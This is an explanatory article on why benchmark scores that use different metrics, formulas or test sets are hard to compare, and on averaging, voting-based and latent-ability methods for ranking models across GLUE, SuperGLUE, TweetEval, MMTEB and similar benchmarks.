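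Scores may not be comparable even when they use the same metric. GLUE includes a separate diagnostic set with categories such as logic and word meaning, all scored with a three-class version of MCC. The GLUE paper advises comparing different models within a category, but not one model's scores across categories, because the examples in each category are a somewhat arbitrary selection.

### Comparing models that took different tests

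A difference between two published scores can come from the models, the test items or the metric. In *Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Acceptability Judgments with the Italian CoLA corpus*, Trotta, Guarasci and colleagues (2021) give StructBERT's CoLA result as an accuracy of 69.2, but this figure is a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They then report that a newer method outperformed earlier BERT-based systems with an accuracy of 86.4. The 17-point difference between the two scores can't be read as a gain because they are on different metrics.

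It is easy to compare scores from different metrics by mistake, because the StructBERT paper's main results table doesn't list the metric for each task. The paper reports a CoLA score of 57.2 for its smaller model in that table and 85.8 in another, which uses accuracy on development data.

The source of the 86.4 has a better comparison. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, report three accuracies on the same CoLA sentences:

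| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 69.1 |
| Ordinary training | 86.2 |
| New method | 86.4 |

The new method's gain over ordinary training was therefore 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs. An accuracy of 69.2 would also have been strange for a leading system, because always answering "acceptable" scores almost the same. At CoLA's class sizes, an MCC of 0.692 corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 87% if the system labels the right share of sentences as acceptable. StructBERT may well have been the better of the two systems, although they were tested on different sentences.

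Two tests can also differ when they have the same name and metric. In TweetEval, Barbieri and colleagues list the winning scores from the original contests beside their own results, but warn that the two are not directly comparable. Their best model scored 31.4 on emoji prediction and the contest winner scored 36.0, but the contest provided about ten times as many training tweets as TweetEval's 45,000. For emotion, the original contest let a tweet have several of 11 emotions, while TweetEval allows only one of four. The table has no contest score for emotion.

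Revisions to a dataset have a similar effect. GLUE's organisers replaced the original version of QNLI, a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, after finding that it allowed an easier solution. Nangia and Bowman report that the large BERT model scored 1.6 points higher on the new test set.

The safest solution is to run both models on the same test. If that isn't possible, running a reference model on both tests can at least show whether one is much easier, provided the scores use the same metric.

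### Averaging unlike metrics

An average can rank models wrongly even when every model takes every test. Suppose two tasks each have two classes of equal size, and every model makes as many false alarms as misses. If a model's accuracy is a, then:

MCC = a² − (1 − a)² = 2a − 1

Model X has accuracies of 0.80 and 0.92 on the two tasks, and model Y has 0.83 and 0.88. The winner depends on which metric the organisers use for each task:

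| Metrics | Average for X | Average for Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on both | (0.80 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.860 | (0.83 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.855 | X |
| MCC on the first, accuracy on the second | (0.60 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.76 | (0.66 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.77 | Y |
| MCC on both | (0.60 + 0.84) / 2 = 0.72 | (0.66 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.71 | X |

Neither model's predictions change. On these tasks, a one-point change in accuracy corresponds to a two-point change in MCC, so the mixed average gives the first task twice the influence of the second. It ranks the models in the same order as a weighted average of accuracies, with weights of 2/3 for the first task and 1/3 for the second. Y has the higher weighted average whenever the first task's weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

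Subtracting 1 in the formula doesn't change the ranking, because it lowers every model's score equally. Only the multiplication by 2 can change it, because it doubles the differences between models on that task. A metric that spreads models further apart implicitly gives its task more weight in the average. Multiplying all scores by 100, as GLUE does, leaves these relative weights unchanged.

The size of the effect depends on the class sizes. If every model labels the right share of items as positive, the number of MCC points per point of accuracy is:

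1 / (2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

When a model labels the correct share of items positive, a difference in accuracy is multiplied in MCC by 2 for balanced classes, by about 2.4 for CoLA and by about 10.5 when 5% of items are positive. Real models may not label the correct share, so the multiplier can be larger or smaller. On CoLA's main test set, the gap between Warstadt and colleagues' best model and the students' majority answer was 10 points in accuracy and 35 in MCC.

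The original GLUE results show how uneven the influence of tasks can be. The paper has scores for 17 baseline models, and the gap between the highest and lowest was:

| Task | Range in points |
|---|---|
| CoLA | 35 |
| STS-B | 25 |
| MNLI | 21 |
| QQP | 11 |
| SST-2 | 10 |
| RTE | 9 |
| QNLI | 9 |
| MRPC | 7 |
| WNLI | 0 |

The two tasks scored only by correlations have the widest ranges of scores. WNLI has no influence on the ranking, because no model did better than always giving the most common answer, and the researchers gave every model the score for doing that. The metric is only one cause of these differences, since some tasks also separate models better than others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes the related point that simple averaging gives more weight to tasks with more room for improvement.

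CoLA's wide range of scores decided at least one comparison on GLUE. A network that used ELMo, an early method for representing words in context, had a GLUE score of 66.4, and GenSen, a general-purpose sentence encoder, had 66.2. The ELMo network led by 27.3 points on CoLA, which added 3.0 points to its lead in the average. On the other eight tasks, GenSen averaged 73.5 and the ELMo network averaged 70.4. GenSen would have had the higher GLUE score if CoLA had counted a tenth less.

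*Vote'n'Rank* (2022) criticises GLUE-style benchmarks because averaging their scores assumes that the metrics are homogeneous. Some benchmarks try to put their scores on a common scale before averaging them. *1GC-7RC* (2026), which tests AI agents on seven research tasks, averages each agent's percentage improvement over a baseline. This removes differences in units, such as seconds and milliseconds, but it doesn't make accuracy and MCC comparable. On a balanced task with errors split evenly between the two classes, raising accuracy from 0.65 to 0.68 is an improvement of about 5%. The same change raises MCC from 0.30 to 0.36, an improvement of 20%.

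*Video Task Decathlon* (2023), a benchmark for autonomous driving, rescales each task using the standard deviation of baseline models' scores, so that the tasks have similar influence. The weights then depend on which baselines the organisers choose. For image tasks, *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) averages the models' ranks instead of their scores.

### One name for different formulas

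Scores with the same metric name may not be comparable, because one name can cover different formulas. Macro F1, for example, has two versions. In *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, Opitz and Burst (2019) call the mean of the classes' F1 scores "averaged F1", and the F1 calculated from the classes' mean precision and mean recall "F1 of averages". They prove that F1 of averages is always at least as high as averaged F1.

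One of their examples comes very close to the maximum gap of 0.5. A small class has 100 items and a large class has 10,100. The classifier gets every item in the small class right, but only 100 in the large class, so its accuracy is about 2%:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small class | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Large class | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

The mean of the two classes' F1 scores is 0.02, but the F1 computed from their mean precision and mean recall is 0.505. Averaging precision and recall first lets the small class's high recall offset the large class's low recall, and the large class's high precision offset the small class's low precision. If the classifier made the same number of errors but split them evenly between the two directions, both formulas would give 0.02.

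The gap is usually much smaller. Opitz and Burst found differences of up to about 2 percentage points in simulations with moderately uneven classes. The choice between the two scores can still change a ranking. In another of their examples, biasing a classifier towards one class raised F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered averaged F1 from 0.49 to 0.48.

Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, because people usually choose macro F1 to give rare and common classes equal importance, and F1 of averages can reward a heavily biased classifier. They ask researchers to at least state which formula they used. SuperGLUE does this for its three-class task, specifying the unweighted average of per-class F1 scores. Opitz later noted that F1 of averages arguably fits its name better, because the harmonic mean is calculated last, but is harder to interpret.

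Scores can be hard to compare even when the formula is identical. The human annotators in Nangia and Bowman's study had almost the same accuracy on MRPC (80.8%) and QQP (80.4%), but their F1 was 86.3 on MRPC and 59.5 on QQP. F1 depends on how common matching pairs are, and they are the majority in MRPC but the minority in QQP. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would think that people were far worse at recognising matching questions than matching news sentences.

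### When a simple average is good enough

Simple averages have the advantage that anyone can recalculate them from the task scores and see how much each task contributed. Adding a new model also leaves the existing models' averages and order unchanged, whereas both can change when evaluators rescale by the highest and lowest scores in the table. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) treats the average as an ordinary statistical quantity, so evaluators can estimate its uncertainty. An uncertainty interval for the average reflects the limited data, but not the choice of metrics.

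Equal weights in the formula don't give tasks equal influence when the scores have different spreads. SuperGLUE's reason for equal weights is fair, since any other weights would need a justification too, but it supports a simple default more than it supports the resulting ranking.

In practice, the average often identifies the same leaders as other reasonable weightings. The top four systems in the StructBERT paper's GLUE table keep their order when CoLA is left out:

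| System | CoLA | Average of nine tasks | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructBERT | 69.2 | 88.97 | 91.44 |
| Adv-RoBERTa | 68.0 | 88.78 | 91.38 |
| RoBERTa | 67.8 | 88.49 | 91.08 |
| XLNet | 67.8 | 88.37 | 90.94 |

Their CoLA scores were within 1.4 points of each other, so the hidden weight made only a small difference. StructBERT's lead over Adv-RoBERTa falls from 0.19 to 0.06.

The average is most reliable when one model leads on every task, because the winner is then the same for any set of positive weights. In TweetEval, giving the language model RoBERTa extra training on tweets improved its score on all seven tasks, and its average rose from 61.3 to 65.2. Nobody needs to defend the averaging rule to conclude that the extra training helped. (A different metric could still reverse the order on an individual task.)

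Another TweetEval comparison is much less certain. The original RoBERTa averaged 61.3, and a version trained only on tweets averaged 61.0. The tweet-only version scored almost 10 points higher on irony, so giving that task about 20% more weight would put that version ahead. The original model's irony score also had a standard deviation of 5 points across three training runs. Its 0.3-point lead in the average is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

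Readers can check a close result by halving the weight of any task with an unusual metric, or by leaving it out. If the order changes, the average doesn't establish which model is better. *Position* (2026) warns that claims that a new model is the best yet become less informative when a benchmark's tasks are very different. It recommends publishing diagnostics beside the average, such as the leader's win rate. Win rates would have shown that the ELMo network and GenSen each won four tasks and tied on one.

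## Ranking models across tasks that use different metrics

An average of accuracies, F1 scores and correlations gives extra weight to the tasks whose metrics spread the models furthest apart. Evaluators who still need one overall ranking can use several other procedures:

| Procedure | How it ranks models | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled mean | Average score on a common scale | A low and a high reference point for each task |
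| Geometric mean | nth root of the product of n task scores | Scores above 0 |
| Harmonic mean | n divided by the sum of 1 / score | Scores above 0 |
| Borda count | One point for each model beaten on each task | The order of the models on each task |
| Copeland rule | Models beaten on a majority of tasks, minus models lost to | The same |
| Kemeny ranking | The overall order that disagrees least with the task orders | The same, and far more computation |
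| Latent-ability index | One ability per model, estimated from all the scores | Many models that took overlapping sets of tests |

### Rescaled means

Evaluators can put tasks on a common scale by rescaling each task's scores between a low and a high reference point, as with the metrics in a compound score. If the low point is the chance level and the high point is a perfect score, this is the correction for chance. It fixes the problem in the earlier example, where the winner on two balanced tasks changed when the organisers scored one task with MCC. An accuracy of 0.92 becomes 0.84, which is also that model's MCC, so the mixed average now agrees with the averages that use one metric for both tasks. The two values match exactly only because every model in the example made as many false alarms as misses.

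The reference points can also come from the results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* uses the lowest and highest scores across repeated random redraws of the test items. A task's influence then depends on which models take part. Suppose three models score 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 on a task, and these scores are rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1. If a fourth model scores 0.40, the first three scores become 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and the task has a fifth of its former influence on how those three models rank overall.

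Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, add that rescaling can't account for how hard each task is. A five-point gain may be easy on one task and take years of work on another.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Equal proportional gains have equal effects on a geometric mean, so raising a score from 0.30 to 0.33 counts as much as raising another from 0.80 to 0.88. Low scores have even more influence on a harmonic mean. Multiplying all the scores on a task by a constant can change a ranking by harmonic mean but not by geometric mean. Subtracting a constant can change either ranking, and converting accuracy to MCC involves both multiplying and subtracting. In the earlier example, the first model has the higher geometric mean when both tasks use accuracy (0.858 against 0.855), but the second does when one task uses MCC (0.762 against 0.743).

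MCC can also be 0 or negative. A single 0 makes the geometric mean 0 however well the model did elsewhere.

In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated several leaderboards with these means, using results from May 2021. The human baseline moved from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. They concluded that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

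On SuperGLUE, however, the new means did not cause the change. The official average covers eight tasks, while the geometric and harmonic means in the paper also include two diagnostic tests on which people did much better than the leading model, DeBERTa. Recalculating all three means from the published scores separates the two effects:

| Tests included | Mean | Human | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
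| Eight official tasks | Arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Eight official tasks | Geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Eight official tasks | Harmonic | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| With the two diagnostic tests | Arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| With the two diagnostic tests | Geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| With the two diagnostic tests | Harmonic | 88.0 | 86.9 |

DeBERTa ranks first on the official tasks whichever mean is used, but humans rank first whenever the diagnostic tests are included. On GLUE, *Vote'n'Rank* found that the geometric and ordinary means put the same seven systems at the top, and the human baseline was not among them.

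### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings

Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings come from social choice theory, the study of voting. They treat models as candidates and tasks as voters, and use only the order of the models on each task, so changing a metric's scale doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking can still depend on which metric is used, since detector B beats A on F1 but loses to it on balanced accuracy.

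Under the Borda count, a model earns one point for each model it beats on each task. Dividing its total by the maximum possible gives its mean win rate, which ranks models in the same order if there are no ties.

The Copeland rule compares models in pairs. A model beats another if it scores higher on more tasks, and its Copeland score is the number of models it beats minus the number that beat it. These wins can form a cycle. With three models, for example, A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, which gives all three a score of 0.

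A Kemeny ranking is the overall order with the fewest disagreements with the orders on individual tasks, where a disagreement is a pair of models ranked the opposite way on one task. If one model beats each of the others on a majority of tasks, it always ranks first. Finding a Kemeny ranking can be impractical, because 30 models have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders and no known method is fast in every case. Colombo and colleagues therefore approximate it with the Borda count, which guarantees only that the total number of disagreements is at most five times the minimum.

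### How an extra model can change a Borda ranking

The main objection to the Borda count is that the order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose model X beats model Y on three of five tasks, so X leads by 3 points to 2. Then model Z joins:

| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks | X | Y | Z |
| Two tasks | Y | Z | X |

X now has 3 × 2 = 6 points, Y has 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7, and Z has 2. Y ranks first, although neither X's nor Y's results have changed on any task.

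The number of models ranked between two others is a poor measure of the distance between them, because it depends on what developers choose to submit. This weakens one defence of counting Z, which is that its place between Y and X on the two tasks that Y won suggests X was a long way behind. Z comes directly below Y on every task, so it could be a slightly weaker copy of Y. Y's developers could take first place just by entering it. If X had won four of the five tasks, they would need four such copies.

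The Copeland rule and the Kemeny ranking both keep X first here, because X beats each of the others on three tasks. Copeland rankings can still change when new models are added. *Vote'n'Rank* measured this by starting with two random GLUE systems and adding the others one at a time. Over 50 runs, the added systems changed the order of the original two about 8 times per run under Borda, about 3 times under Copeland, and never under the ordinary mean.

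Ranks also discard the size of differences. If X leads Y by 0.1 points on three tasks and trails by 20 points on two, X still wins the Borda count by 3 to 2. When the metrics differ, evaluators cannot compare those gaps exactly, but they can tell which ones are smaller than the margin of error. Counting the three 0.1-point leads as ties, worth half a point to each model, would give Y the win by 3.5 to 1.5.

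### Tests on simulated and real leaderboards

Colombo and colleagues compared Borda with the mean on simulated results for 20 systems and 20 tasks, each with 20 test items. The systems had a known true order, and a setting between 0 and 1 controlled the average gap between neighbouring systems. The researchers then corrupted some tasks by drawing new scores that reversed the true order. They measured error as the share of pairs in the wrong order, and counted how many corrupted tasks pushed it above 75%:

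| Procedure | Corrupted tasks needed, at three settings |
|---|---|
| Mean of the scores | 2, 3 and 5 |
| Borda over all the items at once | 5, 7 and 10 |
| Borda within each task, then across tasks | 10, 11 and 11 |

The two-step Borda count therefore failed only when about half of the tasks were corrupted. The comparison puts the mean at a disadvantage because the corrupted tasks also had a larger scale. Neighbouring systems were always 1 point apart on a corrupted task, but could be only 0.2 points apart on an uncorrupted one. With gaps that small, four corrupted tasks outweigh 16 uncorrupted ones in the mean. If the gaps were equal, the mean would also fail only when about half of the tasks were corrupted. The experiment is better evidence that the mean is sensitive to scale than that it is sensitive to corrupted tasks.

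A second test measured the effect of scale alone by multiplying one task's scores by a constant. This can't change the Borda ranking, but for the mean the researchers report errors above 90% after doubling the scores, or after multiplying them by 7 when the systems were further apart. Rescaling clearly makes the mean less accurate, but errors this high are hard to explain, because even an enormous multiplier only makes the mean follow that one task, and a reliable task orders most pairs of systems correctly.

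The choice of procedure mattered less on real leaderboards. Colombo and colleagues ranked 105 GLUE systems by Borda and by mean score, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.92 between the two rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The two GLUE rankings had the same top three, and eight systems appeared in both top tens. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark with 15 systems, the system ranked third by mean score came sixth under Borda.

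*Vote'n'Rank* reports much weaker agreement for 30 GLUE systems:

| | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with the mean ranking | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Same winner as the mean | Yes | Yes |
| Share of the mean's top seven also in the top seven | 100% | 86% |
| Share of the mean's bottom seven also in the bottom seven | 100% | 100% |

The figures for Borda are hard to reconcile. Because the two rankings share the same top seven and bottom seven, they must order 273 of the 435 pairs the same way. A tau of 0.41 would require them to order about 128 of the other 162 pairs differently, which is very unlikely given that the top four places also matched. The tau values may contain a calculation error, so the agreement at the top and bottom is the safer finding.

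The human baseline changed rank much more than the leading systems did. It was 15th by mean score, joint fourth under Copeland, and second under two rules that favour first places. People had the best scores on several tasks but scored very low on a few, such as QQP. A very low score pulls down an average, but under a ranking rule it counts the same as any other last place.

### Diversity and stability

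Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that the trouble with extra models is part of a general limit. They apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting from 1950, to benchmarks that combine task rankings. With at least three tasks and three models, no procedure can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task always decides the overall order.
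- If every task puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on their order on each task.
- The procedure works for every possible combination of task orders.

Borda fails the third condition. Majority voting on each pair satisfies it but can produce cycles, so it doesn't always give a ranking.

Zhang and Hardt also measured two properties of 18 existing benchmarks. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between tasks, from 0 for identical orders to 1 for no agreement. Sensitivity is the largest reordering of the models they could cause through changes that should be irrelevant. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's labels with random ones. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added models from the lower 80% of the leaderboard and checked whether the top 20% changed order.

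Benchmarks with more diverse tasks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the worst change reversed the order of 11% of its model pairs. OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open language models, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change reversed 54%.

The result for averages follows partly from the definitions. Random labels shrink the differences between models on a task, which is the same as lowering the task's weight, and the search could lower a weight to 1% of its original value. Weights that extreme will usually change the overall ranking unless every task ranks the models in the same order, in which case no weights can change it. The milder changes are more informative, because even when every task kept at least half of its labels, 13% of pairs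 in OpenLLM's ranking changed order and one model moved by 45% of the length of the table.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply to the use of Arrow's theorem. They point out that the theorem requires a procedure to handle every possible combination of rankings, whereas real results have structure. They prove that majority voting gives a consistent overall ranking under any of three conditions. One is that any two of the rankings disagree about at most one pair of models. Another is that the models fit on a line, such as from small to large, where each metric favours one point and ranks models lower the further they are from it.

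They tested this on HELM's results for MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects, using metrics as the voters within each subject. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random orders. The ranking was always consistent when the metrics were three versions of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Most of the sets had only three to five models, which makes cycles less likely. When they searched over all the models, they found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Under a Borda-style average of ranks, adding one model changed the order of others in 44 subjects.

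Their practical advice is to check the majority results before choosing a procedure:

1. If the majorities form a consistent order, publish it.
2. If they don't, see whether one model still beats every other.
3. If none does, publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose within the group by the most important metric.

Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public machine learning repository, 40 had a consistent order of models and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model.

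### Missing scores

Large benchmarks are often missing scores for some models on some tasks, because some models are expensive to run or aren't publicly available. Averaging only the available scores favors models that weren't run on the hard tasks. A model that scores 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.5 on an equal number of hard ones averages 0.7, but it would average 0.9 if it were run only on the easy ones.

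When some scores are missing, the Copeland rule can still compare each pair of models on the tasks where both have scores. *Vote'n'Rank* tested this by deleting scores at random and checking how much the top seven changed. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, Copeland was more stable than the mean, which was calculated with median scores in place of the missing ones. In practice, however, missing scores are rarely random. On VALUE, a video and language benchmark, the human baseline has scores for only six of 11 tasks, and Copeland ranks it first based on those six.

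*Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki et al., 2023) handles missing results in a Borda count by averaging over every order that fits the known results. Suppose X beats Y on a task with no result for Z. Z could then be first, second or third. If first place earns 2 points, second 1 and third 0, the average over these three orders is 1.67 points for X, 1 for Z and 0.33 for Y.

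A missing result therefore counts the same as a middle position. This is a neutral guess when nothing else is known, but it helps weak models and hurts strong ones. A developer who expects a model to come last on a task would gain by not submitting a result. Benchmark organisers can prevent this by requiring a core set of tasks and publishing the number of missing scores beside each rank.

### Uncertainty in the overall score

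*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes two ways to put an interval around an overall result. One is a bootstrap that resamples the test items separately for each task. The other is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which assumes that a model's accuracies on different tasks come from a common distribution. This assumption pulls estimates from small tasks towards the model's general level, so a lucky result on 200 items has less effect.

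The paper compares the two in a simulation with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 items. The second model is truly better on the smallest task, by 2.5 percentage points, and equal on the others. It gets 115 of the 200 items right against 100 for the first model, and the two tie elsewhere. The 95% intervals for the first model's average minus the second's are:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | −0.059 to 0.010 |
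| Bayesian model in the paper | −0.021 to −0.003 |
| Same Bayesian model, with equal starting assumptions | About −0.010 to 0.008 |

The second interval excludes 0, which the paper presents as a success because it identifies the better model. That result depends on the starting assumptions, which put the second model's accuracy at 52.5% and the first's at 50%, each with the weight of 4,000 test items. The last row is a recalculation that starts both models at 50%, and its interval includes 0. The example shows how much prior assumptions can matter, but it gives no reason to expect a Bayesian model to identify the better system when there is too little evidence in the data.

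Evaluators can also use the bootstrap to check how stable a ranking is. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues resampled the MMLU questions for rankings based on accuracy, speed and output length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87% of the resamples on average, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%. Evaluators could publish a range of positions for each model, such as "second to fifth".

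### Borda counts in current benchmarks

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses the Borda count to rank models across more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages. The tasks have different metrics, so each task counts as one voter. They test text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of texts and that other programs can use for classification or search. The HELM framework made mean win rates widely known, but it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

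If every task gets one vote, groups of similar tasks have extra influence. MMTEB reduced this problem by removing tasks whose results could be predicted from the others, which helped cut its main multilingual benchmark to 132 tasks, but some overlap remains. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) found that five of nine English datasets for grouping similar texts produced nearly the same model rankings. In a plain Borda count over the nine datasets, those five have a majority of the votes.

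They applied 15 ranking schemes to results from December 2025 and also varied which datasets they included. Only a few models stayed near the top across tasks, schemes and datasets. For classification, Qwen3-Embedding-8B performed strongly under every scheme in all five languages they studied closely, which is more convincing than first place under one scheme.

Borda-style rankings are also harder than averages to manipulate by training on the test tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. Of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks, the median model needed 22 under mean win rate and 13 under the ordinary mean. A large gain on one task can offset many weak results in an average, but under win rates it is worth no more than a narrow first place on that task. The calculation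 doesn't cover submitting weaker copies of a model, which can change a ranking based on win rates but not one based on averages.

### Estimating one underlying ability

A latent-ability index treats benchmark scores as evidence of a general ability that nobody can observe directly. A common formula, from educational testing, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope s, which is higher if the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. A program finds the model abilities, benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores.

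This makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. With a slope of 1, a score of 88% on a benchmark of difficulty 0 and a score of 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 2 both imply an ability of 2. The comparison depends on the accuracy of the difficulty estimates, which require scores from other models on both benchmarks.

The ability estimate is sensitive to small changes in scores near 100%. With the same slope, raising a score from 99% to 99.5% raises the estimate as much as raising one from 50% to 67%, so a few wrong labels can change it a lot.

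The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks in this general way and gives more weight to the most informative ones. A model's score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. In theory, a 10-point difference represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale.

A single ability score can't describe models with different strengths. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that the two models roughly tied on the index. On tasks from Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Both results can be correct, since the index measures what many benchmarks have in common and the work tasks test a particular kind of job. The work-task result is more relevant to choosing a model for similar research, but anyone with different work would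 need to test the models on that work.
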